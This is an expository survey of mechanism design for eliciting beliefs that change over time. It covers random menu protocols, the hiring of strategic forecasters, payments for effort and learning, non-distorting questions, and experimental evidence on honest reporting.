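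The protocol also works when the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as a temperature. If the temperature has known limits, the securities are continuous functions of it, and the proof is the same. Chambers and Lambert extend the result to quantities without limits by mapping them into a bounded space, much as an endless scale can be mapped to the numbers between 0 and 1.

### A test for other protocols

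An elicitor who designs her own payment can check it with a version of the convexity condition for scoring rules. Holding the agent's past reports fixed, let G(p) be the payment he expects if his current tree is p and he is honest from now on. If he reports another tree q and is honest afterward, his expected payment depends on which tree he will hold next period. He averages over those trees using the probabilities in p, so the result is linear in p, like the straight lines in the case of a single belief.

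Chambers and Lambert show that a protocol is strategyproof exactly when, after every possible record of reports, G is strictly convex and the linear function for each report q touches G from below at q. In the last period before the outcome, the outcome takes the place of the next tree. It is enough to check one lie at a time, because an agent who planned several lies could do better by dropping the last one, then the one before it, and so on.

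The test rules out the sum of two separate scores. As shown earlier, such a sum can keep later reports honest only if the agent receives V(p) plus a bonus that depends on his early report F. The linear functions touch G only if the bonus is the same for every F. G(F) is then the average of V under F plus a constant. This is linear in F, so G is not strictly convex.

The averaged A-and-B payment passes. With honest reports, it gives

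G(F) = ½ + ½ ∫ φ(B, F)² dB,

where φ(B, F) is the value of a later choice between the ticket and a sure B, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Each φ is an average over F and so linear in F, which makes its square convex. G is strictly convex because two different second-order beliefs give different values of φ over some range of B.

Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and thinks the test is equally likely to reveal his result or to reveal nothing. If he finds out which before he reports, he expects 0.792 in the first case and 0.708 in the second, or 0.750 on average. If he has to report without knowing, he expects only 0.747. Strict convexity means knowing more before he reports is always worth something to him.

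The test is much less useful for inventing protocols. Building one from convex functions was already hard for second-order beliefs, and each additional period adds another convexity condition. Random menus still satisfy all these conditions automatically.

### How close random menus come to every other protocol

Chambers and Lambert prove that an elicitor gives up very little by using random menus if the payment she would otherwise use is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reports or the outcome change it only slightly. For any strategyproof protocol with continuous payments and any margin, however small, there is a strategyproof protocol with random menus whose payments stay within that margin of the original's for every set of reports and every outcome.

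The proof first treats the original protocol as a single menu. The agent's first report selects a submenu, his next report selects an item from it, and his last report selects a security. This menu usually has infinitely many items, because he can report infinitely many trees. The proof keeps only a finite sample of possible reports in each period, spaced closely enough that the best available report is always near the truth. It chooses the samples period by period, spacing them more closely in later periods, so that rounding in one period does not spoil the choices in another.

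The quadratic score for a pass-or-fail test shows how this works when there is only one belief to elicit. Suppose the elicitor keeps only the reports 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. An agent who believes 0.634 then chooses the security for 0.63, and the rounding changes his payment by less than 0.01 whether he passes or fails. But this finite menu gives him no reason to distinguish 0.634 from 0.633, so the elicitor uses it in 99% of draws and draws from a full-support distribution in the other 1%. The full-support draws make the new protocol strategyproof. They change his average payment by at most another 0.01, so the protocol stays within 0.02 of the quadratic score.

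Two protocols with nearly equal payments can give the agent quite different incentives to make fine distinctions. In the example, only one draw in a hundred gives the agent any reason to distinguish 0.634 from 0.633. The theorem is therefore more useful to a designer who cares about the total cost of the payments than to one who needs very precise reports.

The result is not an exact characterisation, because a protocol might use menus with a continuum of choices in every period. Chambers and Lambert do not know whether drawing finite menus at random can always reproduce such a protocol exactly. It can for a single belief about a pass-or-fail outcome, because Schervish's offers at different prices are two-item menus and cover the proper scoring rules. The theorem also does not cover protocols whose payments jump. *Introduction to dynamic belief elicitation*, a short summary of the work, omits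 this restriction when it says that the class can approximate any alternative mechanism.

Many random menu protocols have continuous payments. Chambers and Lambert show that the simple way of drawing menus described above does, as long as the securities' payments are drawn from a smooth distribution, such as the uniform distribution. A small change in a report then alters the elicitor's choice only when two items are almost tied, which seldom happens. She can also make some menus more likely than others and keep payments continuous, as long as she rules none out. These reweighted versions can approximate every strategyproof protocol with continuous payments, so a designer who wants stronger incentives for certain beliefs can look among them.

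### Menus with deadlines

Fixed periods don't suit a forecaster whose information changes all the time. An elicitor could divide the time from Sunday noon to Saturday noon into 144 hours and use the same protocol, but the first belief tree would have order 144. In their supplement, Chambers and Lambert instead let the agent describe his information structure once, at the start, and update his beliefs from then on. He might say that his estimate of a share price drifts and fluctuates at certain rates, and the elicitor could calculate any belief tree she needed from that.

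The secret random deadlines described earlier replace the fixed periods. Every menu has a deadline, and the menus inside it have later ones. At each deadline, the elicitor uses the individual's latest report to choose for him.

For example, she might draw two choices about Saturday's snow, one due at three o'clock on Tuesday and the other at ten o'clock on Thursday. On Tuesday she decides whether the forecaster gets a sure 0.6 or waits until Thursday, when she chooses for him between a ticket and a sure 0.5. He doesn't know the times or the amounts, so an outdated report at any time might lead her to make the wrong choice for him.

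The number of choices must have no upper limit, because on Sunday the forecaster has beliefs about what he will think on Tuesday, about what he will then expect to think on Thursday, and so on for any longer list of times. A draw with enough deadlines can reveal how his beliefs over five dates are related, which two choices cannot.

For any fixed set of deadlines, the problem is the same as with fixed periods, so the earlier theorem applies. With random deadlines, an agent who follows an optimal strategy must therefore give the right belief trees at sets of times arbitrarily close to any given set. Since his beliefs, by assumption, do not jump immediately after any given moment, the trees he gives must be right at all times.

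The guarantee is slightly weaker than with fixed periods, where honesty remains the only best response even after a false report. In continuous time, the guarantee covers only an agent whose strategy has been optimal so far. An agent who began with a false description of his information may later learn something that the description did not allow for, which he could not honestly report in those terms.

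## Agents with a job, a cost of effort or a task of their own (2018 to 2026)

The protocols so far assume that the agent cares only about what the elicitor pays him, gets his information without effort, and only has to report it. A professional forecaster may care more about getting a job than about the fee, and he may have to work for his information. Someone who takes a test also chooses how hard to try. In each case, payments that would otherwise keep the agent honest can fail or become more expensive.

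### Hiring a forecaster

In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) study an elicitor who can offer no reward except a job. Their example is a politician who may run for president at the next election. She follows a forecaster's predictions during the current campaign, sees who wins, and then decides whether to hire the forecaster.

In their basic model, the agent is equally likely to be a good or a bad forecaster. He knows which he is and wants the employer to hire him either way. A hidden state is equally likely to be high or low. In each of T periods, the agent privately receives a signal about the state and then makes a report. A good forecaster's signals are right more often than a bad one's. At the end, everyone sees an outcome that matches the state, either always or with some error. The employer announces at the start which combinations of reports and outcome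 will lead to a job. She gains 1 by hiring a good forecaster and loses 1 by hiring a bad one.

Suppose first that she can see the signals herself. There are three, each right with probability 0.8 for a good forecaster and 0.6 for a bad one, and the outcome reveals the state. All three signals match the outcome with probability 0.512 for a good forecaster and 0.216 for a bad one. Exactly two match with probability 0.384 for a good forecaster and 0.432 for a bad one, so she should hire him only if all three match. If the outcome matched the state only 60% of the time, she should also hire a forecaster whose signals all contradict the outcome, because three identical signals suggest that he is good and the outcome may not match the state. Deb and colleagues show that the best rule in this benchmark always rewards consistency as well as accuracy.

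The principal can't reward consistency when the signals are private, because a bad forecaster can report the same signal every time. Deb and colleagues prove that her best rule, if she doesn't randomise, is to ask for one prediction on a well-chosen date and hire the agent if it is right.

More reports don't help her because the agent has so few results to choose between. Without randomisation, each series of reports must lead to one of four results: he always gets the job, he never gets it, he gets it if the outcome is high, or he gets it if the outcome is low. If some series guaranteed the job, every agent would send it, and he would avoid any series that ruled the job out. That leaves the last two results, which are bets on high and low, and his reports affect only how long he can wait before choosing between them. Nobody can check his signals, so he can send whatever reports let him wait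 longest, and he loses nothing by waiting. His chance of a job is therefore the same as if she had asked for a single prediction on the last date when he could still choose either bet.

With the same accuracies, and an outcome that reveals the state, the chances of a correct prediction are:

| Signals before the prediction | Good forecaster | Bad forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8000 | 0.6000 | 0.2000 |
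| 3 | 0.8960 | 0.6480 | 0.2480 |
| 5 | 0.9421 | 0.6826 | 0.2595 |
| 9 | 0.9804 | 0.7334 | 0.2470 |
| 21 | 0.9990 | 0.8256 | 0.1734 |

The employer does best to ask after the fifth signal. If she waits much longer, the bad forecaster catches up, because enough weak signals reveal the state to him too. A less reliable outcome would shrink all the differences in the same proportion, so it would not change the best date.

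She doesn't have to bind herself to this rule in advance. After a correct prediction on the fifth signal, the probability that the forecaster is good rises from 0.5 to 0.58, so she wants to hire him. After a wrong prediction it falls to 0.15, so she doesn't. Deb and colleagues prove that she can always do as well without a binding promise, which is unusual in problems of this kind.

The result also holds with many levels of ability and with signals whose accuracy changes over time, as long as the outcome has only two possible values. With three, the agent would have more than two bets to choose from, so the argument above would no longer apply.

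Randomising can improve on a single prediction. An employer who can offer any chance of a job has many more options, such as offering a smaller chance in return for more time to decide. Deb and colleagues work out the best random rule for three signals, in which the chance of a job depends on the order of the signals as well as on how many point each way. They also show that randomising always helps when there are enough periods. They still concentrate on rules without randomising, which they consider more natural for hiring.

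### One prediction is enough for one signal

Chambers and Lambert study a version with a single signal, in which ability can take any value and the employer may randomise. The outcome is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, and the agent's signal is right with probability (1 + γ)/2. Only the agent knows γ, the signal's precision, which ranges from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. The employer gains more from abler agents and loses by hiring the least able.

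If an employer rewards the agent with a chance of a job, the rules that keep him honest are the proper scoring rules. Under the quadratic score, an agent with precision γ gets the job with probability 3/4 + γ²/4, which is 0.75 if he is guessing (γ = 0) and 1 if he knows the answer (γ = 1). If she hires him only when his prediction is right, these probabilities are 0.5 and 1, so she rejects half of the guessers instead of a quarter.

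Chambers and Lambert prove that her best rule is always to hire the agent if his prediction was right, to hire him whatever he predicts, or never to hire him. The choice depends on what she expects to gain from agents who predict correctly and from agents who don't. Suppose again that signals are right with probability 0.8 for good forecasters and 0.6 for bad ones, and that she gains 1 from hiring a good forecaster and loses 1 from hiring a bad one. She should hire everyone if more than two thirds of forecasters are good, because she would then gain on average even from those who were wrong. She should hire nobody if fewer than three sevenths are good. If the share is in between, she should hire only those who were right.

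A more elaborate rule can't improve on this because its extra options would appeal most to the agents she least wants to hire. Suppose she hires agents who predict correctly but also offers a 60% chance of the job whatever happens. Only an agent whose signal is right less than 60% of the time would take this offer. Any other option that could tempt an agent away from the simple bet must also sometimes give him the job after a wrong prediction, which is worth more to him the less able he is. If she loses on average by hiring agents who predict wrongly, she also loses by adding such an option. Chambers and Lambert get the result another way, by writing every honest rule as a random choice between two-item menus, which makes her problem a simple linear one.

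### When the agent cares about the decision

An agent may also care what the elicitor does with his report. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies this problem using the example of a firm deciding whether to expand capacity. Everyone later observes demand for the existing product, whether or not the firm has expanded, so the firm can make the agent's payment depend on that demand.

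Suppose a manager gains k dollars if the firm expands, whatever demand turns out to be, and only he knows k. The firm asks him for the probability of high demand and expands with a probability that depends on his answer. For any given answer, k adds the same amount to his expected payoff whatever he believes about demand. Now compare two managers who have different values of k but the same belief. If managers are honest whatever their k and their belief, the argument that ruled out adding two separate scores implies that the gap between the two managers' best expected payoffs is the same for every belief. That gap equals the difference in k times the probability of expansion, so the probability of expansion can't depend on the report. A firm that asks only about demand therefore can't get honest answers from every such manager and also use those answers to decide whether to expand.

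### Paying for effort

In Chambers and Lambert's second model, the agent chooses his precision γ at a cost c(γ) that rises at an increasing rate. Choosing γ also determines his second-order belief, since his posterior will be (1 + γ)/2 or (1 − γ)/2 with equal probability. The elicitor can't see γ or make the agent pay her.

Suppose she pays a bonus b for a correct prediction. The agent's expected payoff is b(1 + γ)/2 − c(γ), so he raises γ until b/2 equals c′(γ), the marginal cost of precision. She must therefore offer a bonus of 2c′(γ) to get precision γ, and he expects to receive (1 + γ)c′(γ).

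She can't get the same precision for less money with another scoring rule. Under any rule, the agent's marginal gain from precision is half the difference between his pay for being right and his pay for being wrong. That difference must equal 2c′(γ), so she can choose only the pay for being wrong, and she spends least by setting it to zero.

For example, let the cost be 10γ² dollars. To get a precision of 0.5, which means a correct prediction 75% of the time, the elicitor offers a $20 bonus. The agent expects to receive $15 for work that costs him $2.50. A quadratic score would not work. If its maximum payment is $40, the agent's expected score rises exactly as fast as his cost, so he is indifferent between all levels of precision. With a smaller maximum he would do nothing, and with a larger one he would learn the result for certain.

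Suppose information of precision γ is worth 40γ dollars to the elicitor. If she could watch the agent work, she would pay him $10 to learn the result for certain and keep $30. When she can't, a precision of γ costs her 20γ + 20γ² dollars, so she chooses a precision of 0.5 and keeps $5. She can't use McCarthy's solution of selling the agent the business, because the agent would sometimes lose money.

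The bonus may also be too small to make the agent take the job. This can happen only if starting the work has a fixed cost. Suppose his total cost is 14 + 10γ² dollars. A precision of 0.5 now costs him $16.50, and he still expects only $15 from the bonus. The elicitor then adds a fixed payment of

c(γ) − (1 + γ)c′(γ),

which is $1.50 here, and leaves the bonus at 2c′(γ). His expected pay now just covers his cost.

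The supplement gives the bonus for this case as 2(1 + γ)c′(γ), which must be a slip. In the example, this bonus would be $30, and the agent would choose a precision of 0.75. Even at a precision of 0.5, he would expect $24 in total, although according to the text he earns just enough to cover his cost.

### When learning takes many periods

A forecaster usually decides repeatedly whether to keep looking for information. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023, since revised), Li and Libgober ask whether paying him for reports along the way can keep him looking longer than scoring one final report.

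In their model, the agent can search for evidence about an event in each period, at a cost c. If he searches, he finds something with a probability that depends on whether the event will happen, and after one find he has nothing more to learn. The elicitor sees neither his searches nor his findings. She offers menus of rewards that depend on the outcome, and he picks one reward on a date of his choice. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, like the chance of a recommendation. She wants him to keep searching as long as possible if he finds nothing.

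Suppose an analyst is studying whether a start-up will fail and initially gives failure a probability of 0.5. In each period that he searches, he finds a red flag with probability 0.3 if the company will fail and 0.1 if it won't. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the company will survive, so his estimate of the probability of failure drops to 0.44 after one period without a red flag and to 0.22 after five.

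Suppose the elicitor pays the agent 1 for a correct prediction. At the start, searching for one period raises his chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.6. After five periods of finding nothing, one more search is worth nothing to him, because even a red flag would raise the probability of failure only to 0.46 and he would still predict survival. The elicitor could instead pay 1 for correctly predicting failure and 0.28 for correctly predicting survival. One more search after five periods of finding nothing would then raise his expected reward from 0.22 to 0.26. But at the start he would predict failure whether or not he found a red flag, so a single search would be worth nothing.

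As the agent's belief changes, she can only shrink the menu of rewards, because if she raised a reward later, he could do nothing until then and claim it. Cutting the reward for predicting survival makes later searches more attractive, but it also gives him less reason to begin, because it reduces what he expects to get if he searches from the start and finds nothing.

Li and Libgober describe a contract that gets an agent to search as much as possible. An agent who stops early without finding anything may get the full reward if the company survives and part of it if the company fails. For those who stop later, the contract first reduces the reward for failure to zero and then starts to reduce the reward for survival.

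They show that one final report is enough in three kinds of environment:

- finding nothing tells the agent nothing, so his belief stays the same until he finds something;
- any find settles the outcome for certain;
- he can make only one kind of find, such as a red flag.

In the last two cases the agent's belief does change while he finds nothing, but in every period a single scoring rule still motivates him at least as well as any schedule of changing rewards.

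Reports along the way can help when finds are inconclusive and some of them move the analyst's belief in the same direction as finding nothing. Suppose he may also find a green flag, with probability 0.05 if the company will fail and 0.1 if it won't. The probability of a red flag is now 0.25 if the company will fail and 0.05 if it won't. A green flag in the first period lowers his probability of failure to 0.33, and four empty periods lower it to about the same level. A scoring rule depends only on the final belief and the outcome, so for a given outcome it pays almost the same in both cases. An elicitor who receives reports along the way can pay more for that belief early than late, which rewards him for finding something.

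This doesn't help when he can find only red flags. A late red flag brings his belief back to a level it passed earlier, while he was finding nothing. Because the menu can only shrink, she could only pay him less for the late find, even though she wants to encourage him to keep looking.

Li and Libgober prove that, for some combinations of probabilities and given enough periods, changing the rewards over time makes the agent search more. With only two periods, one final report is always enough. They don't give a complete list of the environments where more reports help, but an elicitor can use linear programming to calculate the best contract for her own case.

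Even when one final report is enough, the best scoring rule may differ from the simple bonus in Chambers and Lambert's model. It may need an intermediate option that pays something even after a wrong prediction, because it has to motivate the agent at many beliefs.

### When the agent's own choices affect the score

In the test example, the agent can influence the outcome by failing on purpose. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four answers, and he thinks A is right with probability 0.5 and knows D is wrong. After he answers, the elicitor asks how likely he is to be right and pays him a quadratic score. If he picks A and reports 0.5, he expects a score of 0.75. If he picks D and reports 0, he scores 1 for certain. So he does better by picking D if a correct answer is worth less than half the maximum score.

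The random-price method of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak avoids this problem. An agent who thinks he is right with probability q, and reports q, expects a payment of (1 + q²)/2. He gets 0.625 on average if he picks A and 0.5 if he picks D, so he has no reason to choose the wrong answer. The quadratic score is twice the random-price payment, minus 1 if he is right. That deduction made no difference when the agent could only report, but it rewards him for being wrong once he can affect the outcome.

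In *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) ask which questions an elicitor can pay an agent to answer without changing what he does. The agent has a belief about an unknown state θ, chooses an action a, and receives u(a, θ) from his task. The elicitor then asks for his expected value of some quantity X(a, θ), such as 1 if his answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. She wants a payment that, whatever he believes, makes his true expectation his only best report and leaves his best actions the same as they would be without the payment.

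Paying the agent for either the task or the report, chosen at random, isn't enough, because the question he will face still depends on his action, and he may choose an action that leads to an easier question.

Pęski and Stewart find that the elicitor can always ask about quantities of the form

X(a, θ) = m(a)[u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + k(a),

where m(a) is never zero and d doesn't depend on the action. They call such a question aligned with the task. She first removes m(a) and k(a) from his answer, which leaves his expected value of u + d, and then uses the random-price method on a suitable scale. His expected payment rises with this value, and since his action doesn't affect d, he maximises it by doing his task as well as he can. She can also ask about anything that doesn't depend on his action, such as the probability that A is the right answer.

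For a single multiple-choice question with a fixed reward, the chance of being right is aligned because it is proportional to the expected reward, but in other tasks it may not be. An elicitor who wants to measure confidence can always ask how much the agent expects to lose by not choosing the best action. In each state, this loss is the best possible payoff minus his own, so it has the required form.

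### Why some questions always distort

Suppose an agent has to guess a number from 1 to 4. He earns 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 if he is off by one. The elicitor wants to know how likely he thinks it is that his guess is exactly right. Consider two beliefs that leave him indifferent between guessing 2 and guessing 3:

| Belief | Number is 2 | Number is 3 | Number is 4 | Expected reward from either guess | Chance that 2 is exact | Chance that 3 is exact |
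|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

No payment for this question can work. If one did, he would still be indifferent between the two guesses at P, at Q and at the belief halfway between them. After guessing 2, he gives the same answer, 0.5, at all three beliefs, so his expected total at the halfway belief is the average of his totals at P and Q. After guessing 3, his honest answer changes from 0.5 to 0.25. If honesty is his only best report, his expected total is then strictly convex between P and Q, so at the halfway belief it is below that average. He would therefore strictly prefer to guess 2 there, which contradicts his indifference, and he would also choose 2 at nearby beliefs where 3 is slightly better for his task.

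Pęski and Stewart use the same argument for any two actions that can tie for best while all others are worse. The question must be aligned with the task on each such pair. How much this restricts the elicitor depends on which actions can tie:

| Task | Actions that can tie | Questions that work |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a number, with a penalty for the squared error | Neighbouring estimates | Those aligned on each pair of neighbours |
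| One multiple-choice question | Any two answers | Those aligned across all answers |
| A test that pays for each correct answer | Sets of answers that differ on one question | Those aligned with a weighted sum of the rewards for each question |

The last two rows need some further conditions, including at least four possible answers in the case of a single question.

Asking a student for his expected score on a test therefore works, but asking for the chance that his score will exceed some limit doesn't. Pęski and Stewart illustrate this with a test that asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. Suppose the student's best guess is right with probability 0.4. If he gives it every time, he expects 1.6 points. If he gives each answer once, he gets exactly 1 point. Suppose the elicitor also asks how likely he is to score at least 1, using the random-price method with a $10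 prize. His expected payment is $5.80 if he repeats his best guess and $10 if he gives four different answers. If a point is worth less than $7 to him, he therefore gives four different answers, which lowers his expected score by 0.6 points.

She can also ask how much he expects to improve from the first half of a test to the second. But she has to limit what she pays for the answer, because he could raise his expected improvement by doing badly in the first half. If the test pays enough compared with the question, each point he gives up costs him at least as much as he could gain on the question.

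None of these restrictions apply if the elicitor asks for the agent's whole belief about the state. In the guessing game, she could ask for the probability of each number and pay a strictly proper score that doesn't depend on his guess. This takes more effort from him when there are many states. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*, study an elicitor who asks several narrower questions. They find that if she asks only a fixed set of questions, a robust form of undistorted elicitation is possible exactly when those questions are jointly aligned with the task.

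### Tasks in which the agent keeps learning

Pęski and Stewart extended the analysis in a talk in April 2026. The agent now takes a first action, learns something, and then takes a second action. The elicitor can ask her question before he learns or afterward. What she can ask depends on whether his first action affects what he learns:

| Effect of the first action | Questions that work before he learns | Questions that work afterward |
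|---|---|---|
| It affects neither the outcome nor what he learns | His expected payoff, plus almost any function of his later belief | If the two actions contribute separately to his payoff, the second action's part of it |
| It may affect how much he learns | His expected payoff, plus a linear function of his later belief | None |
| It may also affect the outcome | His expected payoff only | None |

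In the first row, she can also ask about things that don't depend on his actions, such as his current probability of an outcome.

In one of their examples, a student with an average of 80 can take an optional test that counts for a quarter of his final grade. He will soon find out whether he can expect to score 60 or 100, with equal chances. His expected average is 80 whether or not he takes the test, so he is indifferent. Suppose the elicitor uses the random-price method to reward him for reporting his expected average. If she asks before he finds out, he expects 0.82 of the prize either way. If she asks afterward, he still expects 0.82 if he skips the test and answers 80, but he expects 0.82125 if he takes it, because he will then answer 75 or 85. Paying him for the later report therefore gives him a reason to take the test.

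Asking a student how likely he is to end with an average of at least 75 distorts his choice at either date. He is certain to reach that average if he skips the test, but if he takes it, he needs at least 60 points and may score lower. The payment for his answer can therefore persuade him to skip a test that would have raised his expected average.

The earlier question about his expected average works because the elicitor can base the payment on the average he actually gets. Let u be that average divided by 100, and let r be his answer on the same scale. She pays ru + (1 − r²)/2, which is the random-price payment with u in place of the outcome. Once he has answered, he always earns more when u is higher, so he still makes the choices that are best for his average. The payment he expects from an honest answer also rises with the average he expects, so his first action is also the one that is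 best for his average.

The strongest result concerns agents who can choose how much to learn. Pęski and Stewart consider an oncologist who orders either a blood test or a biopsy and then decides whether to prescribe chemotherapy. The biopsy is more informative but invasive. Suppose she initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a high tumour count. Her belief will move to 0.4 or 0.6 after a blood test, and to 0.1 or 0.9 after a biopsy, with equal chances in both cases. If the elicitor pays a quadratic score of up to $100 for her belief after the test, her expected gain from learning is $100 times the variance of that belief. This is $1 for the blood test and $16 for the biopsy, so the elicitor pays her $15 more on average to order the biopsy.

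Other scores don't solve the problem, because every strictly proper score pays more on average to someone who learns more. In the model of costly effort, this extra pay motivated the agent to work. Here it can change the doctor's decision whenever she was close to indifferent. The protocols for belief trees also pay for posteriors, so they create the same incentive for any agent who can choose how much to learn.

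Asking the doctor in advance how likely she is to prescribe chemotherapy doesn't work either. Two doctors may both be indifferent between the tests and give the same answer if they order the blood test, but different answers if they order the biopsy. This leads to the same contradiction as the guessing game.

An elicitor who needs the later belief can reduce the distortion by paying less for it. With a maximum score of $1, the extra payment for a biopsy is 15 cents, which would matter only to a doctor who was almost indifferent about ordering one. But the penalty for a careless report shrinks proportionally.

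## What experiments show about people asked for beliefs over time

Even an agent with no other stakes loses very little by reporting a false second-order belief. In theory, telling the truth may be his single best option, but experiments suggest that people often ignore such small losses and that explaining the payments to them can make their reports worse.

### What a false report costs

Under the A-and-B protocol, Agent C, who expects a posterior of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances, loses very little by claiming that he will learn nothing. If the sure payment B is below 0.2 or above 0.8, the elicitor still values his later choice correctly. Between those points, her error φ̃ − φ grows from zero to 0.15 in size at B = 0.5 and then shrinks back to zero. His average loss is therefore

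½ ∫ (φ̃ − φ)² dB = ½ × 2 × ∫₀^0.3 (t/2)² dt = 0.00225,

where t is the distance from B to 0.2 or 0.8, whichever is nearer. If the most he can earn is $100, the lie costs him about 23 cents on average. To make it cost $5, the elicitor would have to raise the maximum to more than $2,200.

For smaller errors, Chambers and Lambert show that the agent loses at most ε²/2, where ε is the largest error in the agent's reported cumulative probabilities. An agent who is off by 0.1 everywhere loses at most 50 cents on $100. This bound could be tighter. The elicitor's error in valuing a menu is the integral of the agent's error from B to 1, so it is at most ε(1 − B). Averaging half the square of ε(1 − B) over B gives a bound of ε²/6, or about 17 cents on $100.

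The elicitor cannot penalise carelessness heavily while forgiving honest approximation, because both produce the same kind of error.

### Telling people how the payment works

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether people report more honestly when they know exactly what honesty earns them. They used the quadratic score, paid as a chance of winning $8. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw two urns and learned the probability that the computer had selected the red one, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. Their first task was to report that probability, so they only had to repeat the number they had just read.

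Danz and colleagues told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. They varied what else the participants knew, with about 60 people in each group:

| Further information about the payment | False reports, all priors | False reports, priors other than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
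| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With full information, 85% of participants misreported at least once, and the average false report was off by 0.167. False reports tended to fall between the true prior and 0.5. The other three groups did not show this pattern.

Another 60 participants saw no figures at the start, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. They seem to have learned how the payment worked and then reported less honestly.

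The payment rule makes it tempting to report a probability closer to 50% than one believes. A participant who knows that the probability of red is 0.8 and reports it truthfully has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 instead changes these chances to 91% and 51%, while his overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Someone who wants a reasonable chance in both cases may prefer to report 0.7. One participant explained that he mostly stayed near 50–50 because it gave him a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

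Danz and colleagues also removed the belief question. They showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances and told them the probability that each chance would count. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the probability of red was 0.2, about half chose a pair closer to the centre. Misunderstanding the belief question cannot explain these choices, since it was not asked. In the main experiment, participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict false reports.

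Participants in the main experiment also saw two balls drawn from the selected urn and reported a new probability after each draw. These later reports are harder to judge, because a wrong report may be a miscalculation. But when the correct posterior was well away from 0.5, participants with full information reported exactly 0.5 in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without it. The two groups saw matched sequences of draws, so different evidence cannot explain the gap.

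Reports pulled towards the centre seriously distort an elicitor's measure of learning. Danz and colleagues estimate that, at priors of 0.2 and 0.8, the average report lay 28.9% of the way from the truth to 0.5. If Agent C shaded his posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 that much, he would report about 0.29 and 0.71. The variance of his reports would be 0.046 instead of 0.09, so he would appear to learn only about half as much as he did.

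Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition with 142 men and women. When participants did not see figures for the incentives, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. When participants saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

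### What this suggests for the dynamic protocols

The participants in Pittsburgh never had to forecast their own later beliefs, so these results bear only indirectly on Chambers and Lambert's protocols, but the comparison is still discouraging. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowered a participant's chance of winning by one percentage point, and many accepted that loss. If the elicitor rewards Agent C with chances of winning a prize, Agent C can deny that he will learn anything and lose less than a quarter of a percentage point.

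Under the averaged version of the protocol, a person who claims that he will learn nothing raises the part of his winning chance that does not depend on later events from 26.5% to 29.2%. Someone who likes that security may understate how much he expects to learn. The urn experiment did not test this prediction, because it offered no such choice.

Drawing random prices instead of showing a table of payments may not solve the problem. The A-and-B protocol extends the random-price method of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that explaining the original method's incentives also increased false reports. Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding, because participants spent as much time on the tasks with the explanation as without it. In a review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude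 that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

An elicitor could tell people that honesty is best for them and offer the details on request. Only one of the 60 participants who received no figures asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution because an incentive that works best when nobody examines it is hardly working as an incentive. The elicitor would still need a protocol like those of Chambers and Lambert, because her assurance would be false if she added two separate scores instead.

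### Before and after a quiz

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) had 82 participants each take 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Before each quiz, and again afterwards but before seeing the answers, participants gave a probability for each of their possible scores from 0 to 10. They also predicted the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Moore and Healy paid up to $2 for each set of predictions, using a quadratic scoring rule, and up to $25 for doing well on the quiz.

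A participant could have earned the full $4 for predicting his own score by forecasting zero and answering everything wrong. Few seem to have tried this. Only 11 of the 492 easy quizzes had scores of 0 or 1, and only three of those followed forecasts below 2. The much larger reward for a good score probably kept participants from lowering their scores to match their predictions.

People were too sure of their forecasts, especially before the quiz. For each forecast, whether of the participant's own score or someone else's, Moore and Healy found the range of scores that the participant had given about a 90% probability. The actual score fell in that range only 55.1% of the time before the quiz and 85.6% afterward. Risk aversion does not explain the result, since under a quadratic score paid in money it would lead people to report wider ranges than they believed.

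Before the quiz, students reported probability distributions over their scores, not over their later beliefs. Suppose two students both think that every score from 3 to 8 is equally likely. One expects to know her score as soon as she finishes, while the other expects to be as uncertain as before. They would give the same forecast before the quiz. Moore and Healy could therefore measure how far each student's belief moved, but not how far she had expected it to move.

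Their data do set an upper limit on how much a participant could expect to learn. If he thinks all eleven scores are equally likely and expects to know his score exactly after the quiz, he expects his estimate to move by 2.73 points on average. If he expects to learn less, he must expect a smaller change. The participants' estimates of their own scores moved by 3.43 points on average. They could have expected a change that large only if they put a lot of probability on very high and very low scores, and their narrow ranges suggest that they did not.

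The choice of quizzes helps explain the surprise. Before a quiz, participants expected to get 5.36 questions right on average, but they got 8.86 right on the easy quizzes and 0.71 on the hard ones. Their later estimates were close to these results, at 8.64 and 1.50. The large changes may therefore have been a sensible response to information that was more decisive than participants had expected, rather than an overreaction to the quiz.

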